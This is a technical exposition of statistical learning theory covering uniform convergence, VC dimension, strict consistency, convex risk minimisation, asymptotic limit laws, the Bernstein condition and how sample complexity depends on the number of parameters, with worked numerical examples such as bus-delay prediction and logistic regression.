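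Suppose the model has one parameter between −1 and 1, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and losses lie in [0, 1]. With r = 0.001, a thousand centres cover the interval, and at n = 10,000 the largest gap between empirical and statistical risk at a centre is at most 0.023 with probability 95%. Extending this bound from the centres to the whole interval adds 2Lr = 0.002, which raises the bound on the excess risk from 0.046 to 0.050.

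At n = 1,000,000, the grid error would be nearly as large as the sampling error, so a finer grid is better. With 10,000 centres the bound is 0.0055. In general, r has to shrink as n grows, so the number of centres grows with n. With d parameters, that number is of order (1/r)^d, and its logarithm is of order d × ln(1/r). This puts a factor of d and a log(n) under the square root in bounds like the one behind Yang and Bajwa's statement, and the factor of d makes the bound loose when there are many parameters. The log(n) is partly an artefact of using a single grid. Van der Laan notes that for classes that are not too large the supremum is of order 1/sqrt(n), with no logarithm.

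The loss need not be Lipschitz if only convergence matters and not its rate. *Bayesian Multiple Multivariate Distribution-Distribution Regression* (2026) covers a compact parameter set with finitely many balls, applies the strong law of large numbers at each centre and uses uniform continuity between centres. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses the Lipschitz version of the argument in a method for learning preferences from users who compare a language model's answers, where one condition to check is that the log-likelihood changes gradually with the parameters.

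### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis theorem

The covering argument fails for the 0-1 loss because this loss is not Lipschitz in the model's parameters. For example, a threshold rule outputs 1 if x ≥ t and 0 otherwise, so an arbitrarily small change in t can move it past a data point and flip the loss there between 0 and 1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by counting the distinct sequences of outputs that the models can produce on a sample, instead of the models themselves.

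Their argument starts from an imaginary second sample of n points, the "ghost sample", drawn from the same distribution. If a model's empirical risks on two independent samples are close, then both are probably close to its statistical risk. So it is enough to compare the two empirical risks instead of comparing R-hat with R, which depends on the whole distribution. The two empirical risks depend only on 2n points, where a class of yes-or-no rules can give at most 2^(2n) patterns of answers. Rules with the same pattern have the same empirical risks, so they count as one. The number of patterns then replaces K in the union bound, with somewhat worse constants.

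Threshold rules produce few patterns, because a threshold can fall in only 2n + 1 places among the 2n sorted points. With n = 10,000 there are 20,001 patterns, and the logarithm of that is 9.9. Lookup tables can produce all 2^20,000 patterns, with a logarithm of about 13,900. Divided by n, the logarithm for threshold rules is negligible, while the one for lookup tables stays constant as n grows.

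The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules can give a single point either label, but they can't label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0, so their VC dimension is 1. The lookup tables have infinite VC dimension. According to Vapnik, the logarithm of the maximum number of patterns grows in proportion to n for ever if the VC dimension is infinite, and otherwise, from some point on, grows no faster than a multiple of log(n). It can't grow like the square root of n, for example.

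The theorem that follows is the central result about classification with the 0-1 loss. As Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013), in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, summarise it, four properties of a class are equivalent:

- the VC dimension is finite;
- R-hat converges to R uniformly over the class, at a speed that does not depend on D;
- empirical risk minimisation is consistent, again at a speed that does not depend on D;
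- some learning algorithm, of whatever kind, has this property.

The last line is surprising because it means that if empirical risk minimisation fails on a class in this sense, so does every other algorithm. Villa and colleagues cite a result that for rich enough classes, any algorithm and any sample size, there is a distribution on which the expected excess risk is above 1/4. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls uniform convergence in a class of finite VC dimension a "wysiwyg" ("what you see is what you get") guarantee, because the training error is then a good indication of the true risk. For regression with bounded outputs and squared or absolute loss, a similar theorem holds with the fat-shattering dimension in place of the VC dimension.

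As a technical condition, the theorem also requires the largest deviation over the class to be measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined probability distribution. *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) shows that such a condition is necessary, since without it empirical risk minimisation may fail on a class of VC dimension 1. Such a class is unlikely to arise in practice.

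The requirement that the speed not depend on D matters because, without it, even memorising can be consistent. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, all equally likely, each with a fixed label, half of them 0 and half 1. After 10,000 draws, a lookup table has seen about 1% of the inputs and has an error rate of about 49.5%. The error rate falls to 18% after a million draws and 0.3% after five million. The table does eventually learn, but with a billion possible inputs it would need a thousand times as much data, and no single sample size is enough for all such problems. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, takes the consistency of a memorising algorithm as a reason to doubt how useful consistency guarantees are.

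### Strict consistency

For a fixed distribution and a general bounded loss, Vapnik's "Key Theorem" states that empirical risk minimisation is consistent if and only if uniform convergence holds in one direction, so that no model's empirical risk stays far below its statistical risk. He concluded that any analysis of empirical risk minimisation must be a worst-case analysis. The "if" follows as before, because one-sided convergence controls the gap at w-hat and the ordinary law of large numbers controls the gap at w*. The "only if" needs a stronger definition of consistency, because some problems are trivially learnable without uniform convergence.

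If we add one model whose loss is always 0.4 to any class whose losses all lie between 0.5 and 1, the empirical minimiser is always the added model, so its excess risk is zero from the first sample onwards. This holds even if the other models' empirical risks never converge uniformly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) note in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that this can't happen in binary classification with the 0-1 loss, where many other models in a very complex class would also reach an empirical risk of zero.

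Vapnik excluded such cases by requiring strict consistency. For every number c, the lowest empirical risk among the models with a statistical risk of at least c must converge to the lowest statistical risk among those models. In the example, c = 0.5 removes the added model, so the wild models must meet this condition without it.

The class of lookup tables without the correct rule is another example. Every table has a statistical risk of 1/2, since it differs from the constant answer 1 at only finitely many inputs. The excess risk of w-hat is therefore zero and the learner is consistent, though it has learned nothing. It is not strictly consistent, because with c = 1/2 the lowest empirical risk stays at 0 instead of converging to 1/2. *Statistical Learning Theory* gives the theorem without the word "strict", a common simplification, but this class shows that the word is needed.

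Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the strict definition excludes too much. They constructed a nontrivial problem in which the empirical minimiser converges although the empirical risks do not converge uniformly, even among models close to the best one. They also constructed a learnable problem on which empirical risk minimisation fails but another algorithm succeeds. Uniform convergence is therefore sufficient for consistency but, outside ordinary classification and regression, "not at all necessary" (*Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*, 2012).

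### What convexity adds

The argument so far assumes bounded losses and shows only that the risk of w-hat approaches that of w*. If the loss is convex and the number of parameters is fixed, we can drop the boundedness assumption and study the convergence of w-hat itself.

If the convex function R-hat is close to R at the points of a fine grid, it must also be close to R between them. Between two neighbouring grid points, R-hat lies below the chord that joins them and above the chords of the adjacent intervals, extended inwards. These bounds are close together when the grid is fine. *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (Brunel, 2025) relies on the general form of this fact, Rockafellar's result that if convex functions converge at every point of a dense set, they converge uniformly on every compact set inside the domain. The ordinary law of large numbers gives convergence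 at each point and requires only that the expected loss be finite. The loss need not be bounded or have a common Lipschitz constant.

Convexity also limits where the minimiser can be. In the bus problem, the statistical risk R is 1 at w = 5 and 1.09 at both 4.7 and 5.3. Once R-hat is within 0.04 of R at these three points, it is at most 1.04 at 5 and at least 1.05 at the other two. Because R-hat is convex and rises from 5 to 5.3, it keeps rising beyond 5.3. By the same argument it keeps rising as w decreases below 4.7, so w-hat must lie between 4.7 and 5.3. The law of large numbers is therefore needed at only three points, even though the learner chooses from all the real numbers. If the loss weren't convex, R-hat could be lower at w = 40, whatever its values near 5.

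With more parameters, a sphere around w* replaces the two outer points. *Asymptotics for minimisers of convex processes* (2011) shows that the empirical minimiser is inside the sphere if R-hat and R differ inside it by less than half of the amount by which R rises between the centre and the surface. Brunel's version allows several statistical minimisers, as long as they form a bounded closed set. With probability 1, an empirical minimiser exists once n is large enough, and its distance to this set goes to zero.

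The excess risk can converge to zero without the empirical minimiser converging to a point. Brunel gives an example in which the data have a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and the loss is the inner product of x and w, with w in the unit ball. In one dimension, w lies between −1 and 1 and the loss is x × w. Since x has mean zero, every w has zero risk and is therefore a statistical minimiser. The empirical minimiser is −1 if the sample mean is positive and 1 if it is negative. It never stops switching between the two as data arrive, though its excess risk is always zero.

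If R is strictly convex, it has at most one minimiser w*. If two different models both had the lowest risk, strict convexity would give their midpoint an even lower risk, which is a contradiction. When w* exists, Brunel's theorem gives convergence of w-hat to w* in parameters as well as in risk.

Only the statistical risk needs a single minimiser, and the losses and the empirical risk may have flat parts. Suppose the bus passenger's loss is |w − Z| instead of the squared error. With 100 arrivals, any number between the 50th and 51st smallest delays minimises the empirical risk, so the empirical minimisers form an interval. If the delays have a positive density around their median, the statistical risk is strictly convex there, its minimiser w* is the median, and the interval shrinks to w* as n grows.

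### Missing minimisers and infinite risks

Brunel's theorem guarantees an empirical minimiser only when n is large enough, and for smaller n there may be none. Suppose a learner uses cross-entropy to estimate the probability p of a rare event, such as a bus failing to come. The best estimate is the true probability, here 0.01, and the empirical minimiser is the observed frequency. Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, use this model to show how little one may learn about a small sample from the asymptotic theory. The probability that 100 draws contain no such event is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The estimate is then 0, so the loss when a bus fails to come is −log 0, which is infinite. Such a failure has positive probability, so the statistical risk of the estimate is also infinite.

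The probability that the event never appears in 1,000 draws is about 1 in 23,000. As the sample grows, the estimate converges to 0.01, and its excess risk goes to zero with high probability. But the probability of missing the event, 0.99^n, is never zero, so the *expected* excess risk is infinite for every n. The guarantee here can therefore hold only with high probability, not on average like the bus learner's σ²/n. Smoothing solves the problem, as Avetisyan and colleagues point out. For example, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data turns 0 out of 100 into 1 out of 102, or 0.0098.

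When the loss is unbounded, the learner can choose the worse model even from a large sample, although all the risks are finite. Let model A have a loss of 0 except on one draw in a million, when its loss is a million, and let model B always have a loss of 0.5. The risk of A is 1, so B is better. But in 10,000 samples the rare draw fails to appear 99% of the time, and the learner then chooses A. For any larger n there is a similar pair with an even rarer and larger loss. Vapnik notes that without further information about the losses or the distribution, no bound like the one for bounded losses is possible. For each such pair the learner eventually picks B, but no one can say in advance how many samples that takes. The bus problem avoids this difficulty because its variance is fixed at 1, while the variance of A's loss is about a million.

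In logistic regression, the empirical risk can be strictly convex and still have no minimiser, because strict convexity guarantees only that there is at most one. Let x be 1 or −1, let the score be w × x, and let the label agree with the sign of x with probability 0.9. The loss is log(1 + exp(−w)) for a point that agrees and log(1 + exp(w)) for one that does not, and the statistical risk has its minimum at w* = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If all the points in the sample agree, the data are separable, which means that some model classifies every training point correctly. The empirical risk is then log(1 + exp(−w)), which is strictly convex but keeps decreasing towards 0 as w grows, without reaching it. It is 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10.

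A sample of ten points is separable 35% of the time, and a sample of a hundred about once in 38,000 samples. Extra parameters make separation more likely. On a separable sample, an algorithm that keeps lowering the empirical risk keeps increasing w for as long as it runs. At w = 10 the statistical risk is 1.00, against 0.33 at w*, although the error rate is 10% at both.

The usual remedy, as Villa and colleagues note for losses in general, is to define the learner's output as an almost-minimiser. If the empirical risk of the output is within e of the lowest possible value, e is called the optimisation error and the bound becomes 2Δ + e. For logistic regression, w also has to be restricted to a bounded range, because if w can be any real number, the losses are unbounded and Δ is infinite.

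If the label always agrees with the sign of x, the statistical risk itself has no minimiser, so w-hat has no w* to approach. Convergence can then be stated only in terms of risk.

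## What converges at 1/sqrt(n): risk, parameters and the role of curvature

Uniform convergence guarantees that the excess risk goes to zero, and strict convexity then guarantees that w-hat approaches w*, but the two may converge at different rates. Yang and Bajwa give the same rate, 1/sqrt(MN), for both, although the strict convexity they use to get from the risk to the minimiser proves convergence without giving a rate.

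Two inequalities relate distance and risk. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, a model's excess risk is at most L times its distance from w*. If the risk is strongly convex with constant λ, the excess risk is at least λ/2 times the squared distance. Suppose L = λ = 1 and n = 10,000. A distance of 1/sqrt(n) = 0.01 then guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.01, but an excess risk of 0.01 only guarantees a distance of at most sqrt(0.02), or about 0.14. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 from a risk bound of 1/sqrt(n) alone would take 400 million samples. In general, as van der Laan notes, an excess risk of order 1/sqrt(n) typically implies only a distance of order n^(-1/4).

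If the risk is smooth and w* is not on the edge of the class, the two statements can't both be sharp. The gradient of R is zero at w*, so close to w* the risk rises no faster than a multiple of the squared distance. If the distance is of order 1/sqrt(n), the excess risk is therefore at most of order 1/n, as in the bus problem.

### The limit law for a curved risk

Suppose the losses are smooth, w* lies inside the class, and the risk curves upwards at w* in every direction. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R at w*, measures this curvature. With one parameter, H is the second derivative.

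The gradient of the empirical risk is zero at w-hat. Near w* this gradient is approximately g + H(w − w*), where g is the average of the gradients of loss(w*, Z_i) over the n data points. Setting it to zero gives

w-hat − w* ≈ −H^(-1) g

The gradient for a single data point varies from point to point, but its mean at w* is zero, because w* minimises R. Write S for its covariance matrix. An average of n independent draws has covariance S/n and, by the central limit theorem, an approximately normal distribution. So w-hat is approximately normal around w*, with covariance

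H^(-1) S H^(-1) / n

The typical distance is therefore of order 1/sqrt(n). For the bus learner, the gradient at w* is 2(μ − Z), so S = 4σ² and H = 2. The formula then gives the familiar variance σ²/n.

The excess risk close to w* is half of (w-hat − w*)ᵀ H (w-hat − w*). Averaging this over samples gives

E[R(w-hat)] − R(w*) ≈ tr(H^(-1) S) / (2n)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix.

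If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the data, and the class contains the true distribution, then H = S. The trace is then the number of parameters d, so the excess risk is d/(2n), a formula that contains neither the curvature nor the noise. In the logistic regression example, where the label agrees with the sign of x with probability 0.9, both H and S are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With 10,000 samples, the typical error in w is 1/sqrt(0.09 × 10,000) = 0.033, and the expected excess risk to leading order is 0.00005. If the label agrees with probability 0.99, the curvature drops to 0.0099 and the typical error in w triples to 0.10, but the excess risk is still 0.00005. When the risk is flatter, the estimate of w is less precise, but an error of a given size in w also raises the risk less.

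When the true distribution is not in the class, H and S differ, and the excess risk becomes d_eff/(2n), where d_eff is the trace of H^(-1) S. Ostrovskii and Bach (2018) call d_eff the effective dimension in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*. If the bus learner uses a likelihood with standard deviation 1 but the delays have a standard deviation of 10, the effective dimension is 100, although the model has one parameter. It can also be smaller than d, and would be 0.01 if the delays had a standard deviation of 0.1. For the straight line fitted to a parabola with noise of variance 1, the effective dimension is 2.23 instead of 2 because the line's misfit adds to the gradient noise, which is why its estimation error was 2.23/n.

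For a correct likelihood model we also know how the excess risk varies between samples. By Wilks's theorem, 2n times the excess risk approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables. With 10 parameters and 10,000 observations, the excess risk averages about 0.0005 and is below about 0.0009 in 95% of samples.

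By the Cramér-Rao inequality, no unbiased estimator in such a model has a smaller covariance than H^(-1)/n, so the distance cannot be of smaller order than 1/sqrt(n) for these estimators. Avetisyan and colleagues add that this does not cover biased estimators, and that the biased James-Stein estimator shows why the distinction matters.

These are statements about the limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2009 a bound that holds for every n and needs no smoothness. If each loss is strongly convex with constant λ and Lipschitz with constant L, then with probability at least 1 − δ

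R(w-hat) − R(w*) ≤ 4L² / (δλn)

With L = λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the right side is 0.008. The factor 1/δ makes the bound loose for small failure probabilities, and its discoverers suspected that log(1/δ) could replace 1/δ. Avetisyan and colleagues use a result of Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) to give a bound with log(1/δ), but it has an extra factor of log(n).

Yang and Bajwa's example of a regulariser, (λ/2)||w||², makes their objective strongly convex. For a fixed λ, their rate for the minimiser is right, but their rate for the risk is too slow by a factor of about sqrt(n).

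### When the minimum is flat

Yang and Bajwa assume only that the regulariser is strictly convex and smooth, however, and a strictly convex function can be flat at its minimum. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let w lie between −1 and 1, and take the loss

|w|^p / p − z × w

for some p greater than 1. Since z has mean zero, R(w) = |w|^p/p, so w* = 0 and the lowest risk is 0. The function is strictly convex for every such p, but for p > 2 its second derivative at 0 is zero, so the limit law doesn't apply.

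The empirical risk is |w|^p/p − m × w, where m is the sample mean of z. Setting its derivative to zero gives |w|^(p−1) = |m|, with w on the same side of zero as m. Hence

|w-hat| = |m|^(1/(p−1)) and R(w-hat) − R(w*) = |m|^(p/(p−1)) / p

The sample mean is typically about 1/sqrt(n) from zero, so the distance is of order n^(-1/(2(p−1))) and the excess risk is of order n^(-p/(2(p−1))). The last two columns give the values for a million samples when |m| is 0.001.

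| p | Rate of the distance | Rate of the excess risk | Distance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | n^(-1) | n^(-3/2) | 0.000001 | 0.0000000007 |
| 2 | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1) | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
| 3 | n^(-1/4) | n^(-3/4) | 0.03 | 0.000011 |
| 4 | n^(-1/6) | n^(-2/3) | 0.1 | 0.000025 |
| 10 | n^(-1/18) | n^(-5/9) | 0.46 | 0.000046 |

For p = 4, halving the distance takes 64 times the data, and for p = 10 it takes 262,144 times. Halving the excess risk takes only 2.8 and 3.5 times the data, respectively. As p increases, the minimiser can converge as slowly as we like, but the excess risk always shrinks at least as fast as 1/sqrt(n). On a bounded range w⁴/4 is strictly convex and smooth, so strict convexity alone doesn't guarantee that the minimiser converges at 1/sqrt(n). The excess risk still converges at least that fast, at least with a fixed number of parameters, but with infinitely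 many it may not. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed a strictly convex problem in which the lowest risk is at most 0.01, while the only empirical minimiser has a risk of at least 0.5 for every n.

The case p = 4 occurs in ordinary statistics. Suppose a passenger predicts a bus's delay Z with the w that minimises the expected value of |w − Z|, which is the median delay. Suppose also that delays, measured from their median, lie between −1 and 1 with density (3/2)z², so very few buses arrive close to the median. The derivative of the risk is the probability of a delay below w minus the probability of one above it. This equals w³, so the risk is w⁴/4 plus a constant. With a million arrivals, the sample median is still off by about 0.1, a twentieth of the whole range of delays.

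A similar result holds for every convex risk. Ramdas and Singh (2012), in *Optimal rates for first-order stochastic convex optimization under Tsybakov noise condition*, consider learners who query a convex Lipschitz function T times and receive a noisy value and a noisy gradient each time. If the function grows at least as fast as the distance from its minimiser raised to the power κ, the best possible worst-case rates are those in the table, with κ in place of p and T in place of n. These rates depend only on the function's growth around its minimiser.

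The proof that no method is faster uses two such functions whose minimisers lie a distance 2a apart and which differ only on a strip of width 4a. Their gradients differ there by about a^(κ−1), but T noisy gradients determine the true gradient only to within about 1/sqrt(T). If a^(κ−1) is about 1/sqrt(T), no method can reliably distinguish the two functions, so its estimate of the minimiser will often be wrong by about a.

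Their own algorithm must be given κ in advance, whereas empirical risk minimisation does not need it. Avetisyan and colleagues show that, for convex losses with a single statistical minimiser, a sample size of order ε^(-2(κ−1)/κ) brings the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation below ε. They also solve exactly an example with normally distributed noise. With one parameter and noise of variance 1, reaching an excess risk of 0.0001 with probability 95% takes about 38,000 samples for κ = 2 and 3.8 million for κ = 4.

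For κ = 1, in the same example, four samples are enough for any ε below 1. The risk then has a corner at w*, and a small disturbance of the empirical risk doesn't move the minimiser. The risk of the passenger who minimises |w − Z| has such a corner if 60% of the buses arrive exactly 5 minutes late, 20% earlier and 20% later. With 100 arrivals, the probability that the sample median differs from 5 is below one in a billion.

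### The worst case for the risk

In all these examples the excess risk falls faster than 1/sqrt(n). To find a problem where it does not, we have to let the problem change with n. Take the loss

−z × w + (λ/2)w²

with w between −1 and 1 and z equal to +1 or −1. The mean of z is either θ or −θ, where θ = 1/sqrt(n), the learner doesn't know which, and λ is no larger than θ.

If the mean is θ, the risk −θw + (λ/2)w² falls until w = 1, so w* = 1, where the risk is −θ + λ/2, which is at most −θ/2. Any w of zero or less has a risk of at least 0, so its excess risk is at least θ/2. By symmetry, if the mean is −θ, any w of zero or more has an excess risk of at least θ/2. So any w a learner returns has an excess risk of at least θ/2 in at least one of the two cases.

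With n = 10,000, θ is 0.01, so the sample contains on average 5,050 values of +1 in one case and 4,950 in the other, with a standard deviation of 50. The midpoint is one standard deviation from each. Taking a majority vote gives the wrong answer in about 16% of samples, and no rule has a lower error probability in both cases. Any learner, whether or not it minimises the empirical risk, therefore has an expected excess risk of at least about

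0.16 × θ/2 = 0.08 / sqrt(n)

in one of the two cases. For n = 10,000 this is 0.0008, sixteen times the 1/(2n) of a correct likelihood model with one parameter.

When λ = θ, each loss is strongly convex, so strong convexity does not guarantee a rate faster than 1/sqrt(n) if its constant may shrink as n grows. The bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is consistent with this, because with λ = 1/sqrt(n) the factor 1/(λn) equals 1/sqrt(n).

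For any fixed problem of this kind, the excess risk eventually falls much faster. With θ still at 0.01, λ set to zero and the sample increased to a million, the midpoint is ten standard deviations away, and the probability of a wrong majority is around 10^(-23). The 1/sqrt(n) rate is the best guarantee that covers every Lipschitz convex problem at a given n, a result Ramdas and Singh credit to Nemirovski and Yudin (1983). It is far too pessimistic about the risk for a typical smooth problem with a fixed distribution and some curvature.

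### The Bernstein condition

The covering argument gives 1/sqrt(n) for every problem because it bounds the error of R-hat separately at w-hat and at w*. But the learner only compares the two models on the same sample, so much of the noise cancels. For example, a bus that is 20 minutes late adds a large loss to the guess 5 and nearly the same loss to the guess 5.1. Van der Laan turns this observation into a proof in three steps.

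The first step is an inequality that holds in every sample. Since w-hat has the lowest empirical risk, R-hat(w*) − R-hat(w-hat) is never negative, and adding it to the right side of an identity gives

R(w-hat) − R(w*) ≤ [R-hat(w*) − R-hat(w-hat)] − [R(w*) − R(w-hat)]

The right side is the error that the sample makes in measuring the difference between the two models.

For a fixed model w, this error is an average of n independent terms, so it is of order s(w)/sqrt(n), where s(w) is the standard deviation of loss(w, Z) − loss(w*, Z). We need a bound on the error that holds for all models in the class at once, as in uniform convergence, but that also gets tighter for models close to w*.

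The last step uses the Bernstein condition, which requires a constant c such that for every model in the class

s(w)² ≤ c × [R(w) − R(w*)]

Models almost as good as w* must then have almost the same losses as w*. Let r be the excess risk of w-hat. If we ignore constants and the effect of covering the whole class, the first two steps give r ≤ s(w-hat)/sqrt(n), and the condition turns this into r ≤ sqrt(c × r/n). Dividing by sqrt(r) and squaring gives r ≤ c/n.

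In the bus problem, the loss difference between a guess w and the best guess 5 has standard deviation 2|w − 5|, and the excess risk is (w − 5)², so the condition holds with c = 4. With 100 buses, the noise in comparing 6 with 5 is 0.2 and the difference in risk is 1, so the learner will practically never choose 6. For 5.1, the noise is 0.02 and the difference in risk is 0.01, so 100 buses are too few to rule it out. The noise equals the difference in risk when the excess risk is c/n = 0.04.

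Van der Laan's sufficient conditions are that the variance of the loss difference is at most a multiple of the squared distance and that the risk rises at least quadratically. A strongly convex risk over a convex class satisfies the second. The class matters as well as the loss. Suppose that the bus learner may guess only 4 or 6, and that the mean delay is 5.1. The risks of the two guesses differ by 0.4, and with 100 buses the standard error of the estimated difference is also 0.4. The learner picks the worse guess in 16% of samples, so its expected excess risk is 0.063, against 0.01 for a learner who may choose any number. With 10,000 buses and a mean of 5.01, the expected excess risks are 0.0063 and 0.0001. A class of two models can have a larger estimation error than a class of infinitely many, because the two good candidates are far apart with nothing between them.

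The Bernstein condition doesn't require a convex loss, either. Under 0-1 loss, suppose the class contains the Bayes optimal model and for every email one label has a probability of at least 0.8. Wherever a filter disagrees with the Bayes optimal one, its expected loss is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 higher, so the probability of disagreement is at most the excess risk divided by 0.6. The two losses differ only at those emails, and by at most 1, so the variance of their difference is at most the probability of disagreement. The condition therefore holds with c = 1.67.

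A weaker condition gives a rate between the two extremes. If s(w)² is at most a multiple of the excess risk to the power α, with α between 0 and 1, the inequality becomes r ≤ r^(α/2)/sqrt(n) up to constants, so r is of order n^(-1/(2−α)). This rate is 1/sqrt(n) when α = 0 and 1/n when α = 1. For the loss |w|^p/p − zw with p of at least 2, the variance of the loss difference is w² and the excess risk is |w|^p/p, so α = 2/p and the formula gives the exponent p/(2(p−1)) from the table. In the two-point problem with λ = 0, the smallest constant c that works is about 2 × sqrt(n), so c/n is again of order 1/sqrt(n).

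In a large class the cost of covering all the models at once is no longer a detail. Van der Laan measures it by the critical radius, δ_n. For each distance δ, take the models whose losses differ from those of w* by at most δ in root mean square, and ask how closely their loss differences can match a sequence of random plus and minus signs on the sample. The critical radius is the smallest δ at which the average match is no more than δ². If the losses are bounded and the Bernstein condition holds, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − η, at most a constant times

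δ_n² + log(1/η)/n

With a fixed number of parameters, δ_n² is of order 1/n. For functions of d inputs with smoothness β, it is the regression rate of Jiao and colleagues, n^(-2β/(2β + d)), provided that β > d/2. Both rates are faster than the 1/sqrt(n) that the plain uniform bound would give, although convergence is slower for the larger class.

### How many samples the limit law needs

An estimate such as d/(2n) is accurate only when n is large enough that w-hat lies in the region where the risk is close to a parabola. The size of that region can matter a lot. For example, adding a little curvature to the loss with p = 4 gives the risk 0.005w² + w⁴/4. The Hessian at zero is 0.01 and S is 1, so the limit law predicts a typical distance of 100/sqrt(n). The exact distance solves 0.01w + w³ = m, with m = 1/sqrt(n).

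| Samples n | Distance, limit law | Distance, exact | Excess risk, limit law | Excess risk, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |

Below about a million samples, the fourth-power term dominates and the distance shrinks as n^(-1/6). A researcher measuring the rate at a few thousand samples would not see 1/sqrt(n), even though the limit law applies to this problem.

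Ostrovskii and Bach ask how many samples the empirical minimiser needs to come within a constant factor of the excess risk given by the limit law. In least squares the risk is quadratic everywhere, so the learner needs only enough data for the curvature of R-hat to be within a factor of two of that of R in every direction. If the inputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, a constant multiple of d + log(1/δ) samples achieves this with probability 1 − δ.

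For other losses the curvature changes as w moves away from w*. Spokoiny (2012) showed that a sample size proportional to the effective dimension can be enough, but under strong assumptions about the data at every w. Ostrovskii and Bach make assumptions about the data only at w*, but they also require the loss to be self-concordant. This means that its third derivative is bounded in terms of its second, so the curvature cannot change abruptly. If the third derivative is at most a multiple of the second to the power 3/2, a sample of order d_eff × d is enough. For logistic regression the third derivative is bounded only by a multiple of the second derivative itself, and the sample size then has an extra factor ρ, which depends on the curvature of the risk at w*.

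For a correct model with 100 parameters, d_eff × d is 10,000, and a sample size of that order is sufficient for logistic regression, while a multiple of about 100 is sufficient for least squares. The constants are unspecified, and logistic regression may need fewer samples than this. Under a further assumption about the inputs near w*, Ostrovskii and Bach reduce the requirement to nearly the larger of d and d_eff. They also construct a variant of the logistic loss that has the stronger form of self-concordance and so avoids the factor ρ.

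The logistic example with one parameter shows why curvature matters. When the label agrees with the sign of x with probability 0.9, a sample of 10 has no minimiser 35% of the time. At probability 0.99, a sample of 100 has none 37% of the time, and at 0.999, a sample of 1,000 has none 37% of the time. In all three cases the number of parameters and the effective dimension are 1, and the limit law predicts an excess risk of 1/(2n). But the curvature at w* falls from 0.09 to 0.0099 to 0.001, and the sample size needed for that prediction to be useful grows in proportion to the inverse of the curvature.

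Later results measure how quickly the error approaches the limit. Most of them cover variants of stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters a little after each example, rather than the exact empirical minimiser. Avetisyan and colleagues report that one variant, ROOT-SGD (2022), has an expected squared distance equal to the limit value, tr(H^(-1) S H^(-1))/n, plus a remainder of order n^(-3/2) up to logarithms. Ignoring logarithms, the remainder relative to the limit value is then a constant times 1/sqrt(n), or about 1% at 10,000 samples if the constant is 1.

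The normal approximation can take longer to become accurate. For stochastic gradient descent that averages its parameters over all steps, Sheshukova and colleagues (2026) bound the approximation's largest error in the probability of any convex region by a multiple of n^(-1/4). If the constant is 1, the bound is 0.1 at 10,000 samples, so a region meant to contain w* 95% of the time might contain it only 85% of the time. At a million samples the bound is 0.03, and the region might contain w* only 92% of the time.

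## How the number of parameters enters the rate, and what regularisation changes

The excess risk d/(2n) and the normal approximation apply when the number of parameters d stays fixed as n grows. Many models have about as many parameters as data points, or more. For these, the bound that Yang and Bajwa rely on is vacuous, and the question is how much of its factor d is inherent to the problem and how much comes from the covering argument used to prove the bound.

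Researchers usually study this for convex losses that are 1-Lipschitz on the unit ball, the set of all parameter vectors w of length at most 1 in d dimensions. The sample complexity is the number of samples that brings the excess risk below a target ε with reasonable probability, whatever the distribution D. Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables*, put three sample complexities side by side. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

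- uniform convergence over the whole ball takes d/ε² samples;
- a guarantee for every empirical minimiser takes d/ε + 1/ε²;
- stochastic gradient descent takes 1/ε², and no method can manage with fewer.

For a target of ε = 0.01, these formulas give the following.

| Parameters d | Uniform convergence | Every empirical minimiser | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |
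| 1,000 | 10 million | 110,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |

In terms of n, the worst excess risk of an empirical minimiser is of order d/n + 1/sqrt(n). The two terms are equal at n = d², which is a million samples for a model with 1,000 parameters. For larger n, the second term dominates, so the worst case has the originally claimed rate of 1/sqrt(MN), which does not depend on d. Ten machines with 1,000 samples each give only n = 10,000, where d/n is 0.1 and 1/sqrt(n) is 0.01 for the same model. If d grows in proportion to n, the first term does not shrink.

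The count for uniform convergence needs one adjustment, because adding the same random constant to every model's loss can push R-hat far from R everywhere without moving either minimiser. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure each loss relative to its value at the origin.

### A direction missing from the sample

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that empirical minimisers can need d/ε samples. His example uses 2^(d/6) unit vectors in d dimensions, where the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. Each data point is a random subset V that includes each vector with probability 1/2. The loss of a parameter vector w is the larger of 1/2 and the maximum inner product of w with a vector in V.

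The loss at the origin is always 1/2, the lowest possible value. The loss at one of the vectors, v, is 1 if v belongs to V and 1/2 otherwise, because the other vectors contribute at most 1/2. The statistical risk of v is therefore 3/4. But if v is missing from all n sampled subsets, its empirical risk is 1/2, so v is an empirical minimiser with an excess risk of 1/4.

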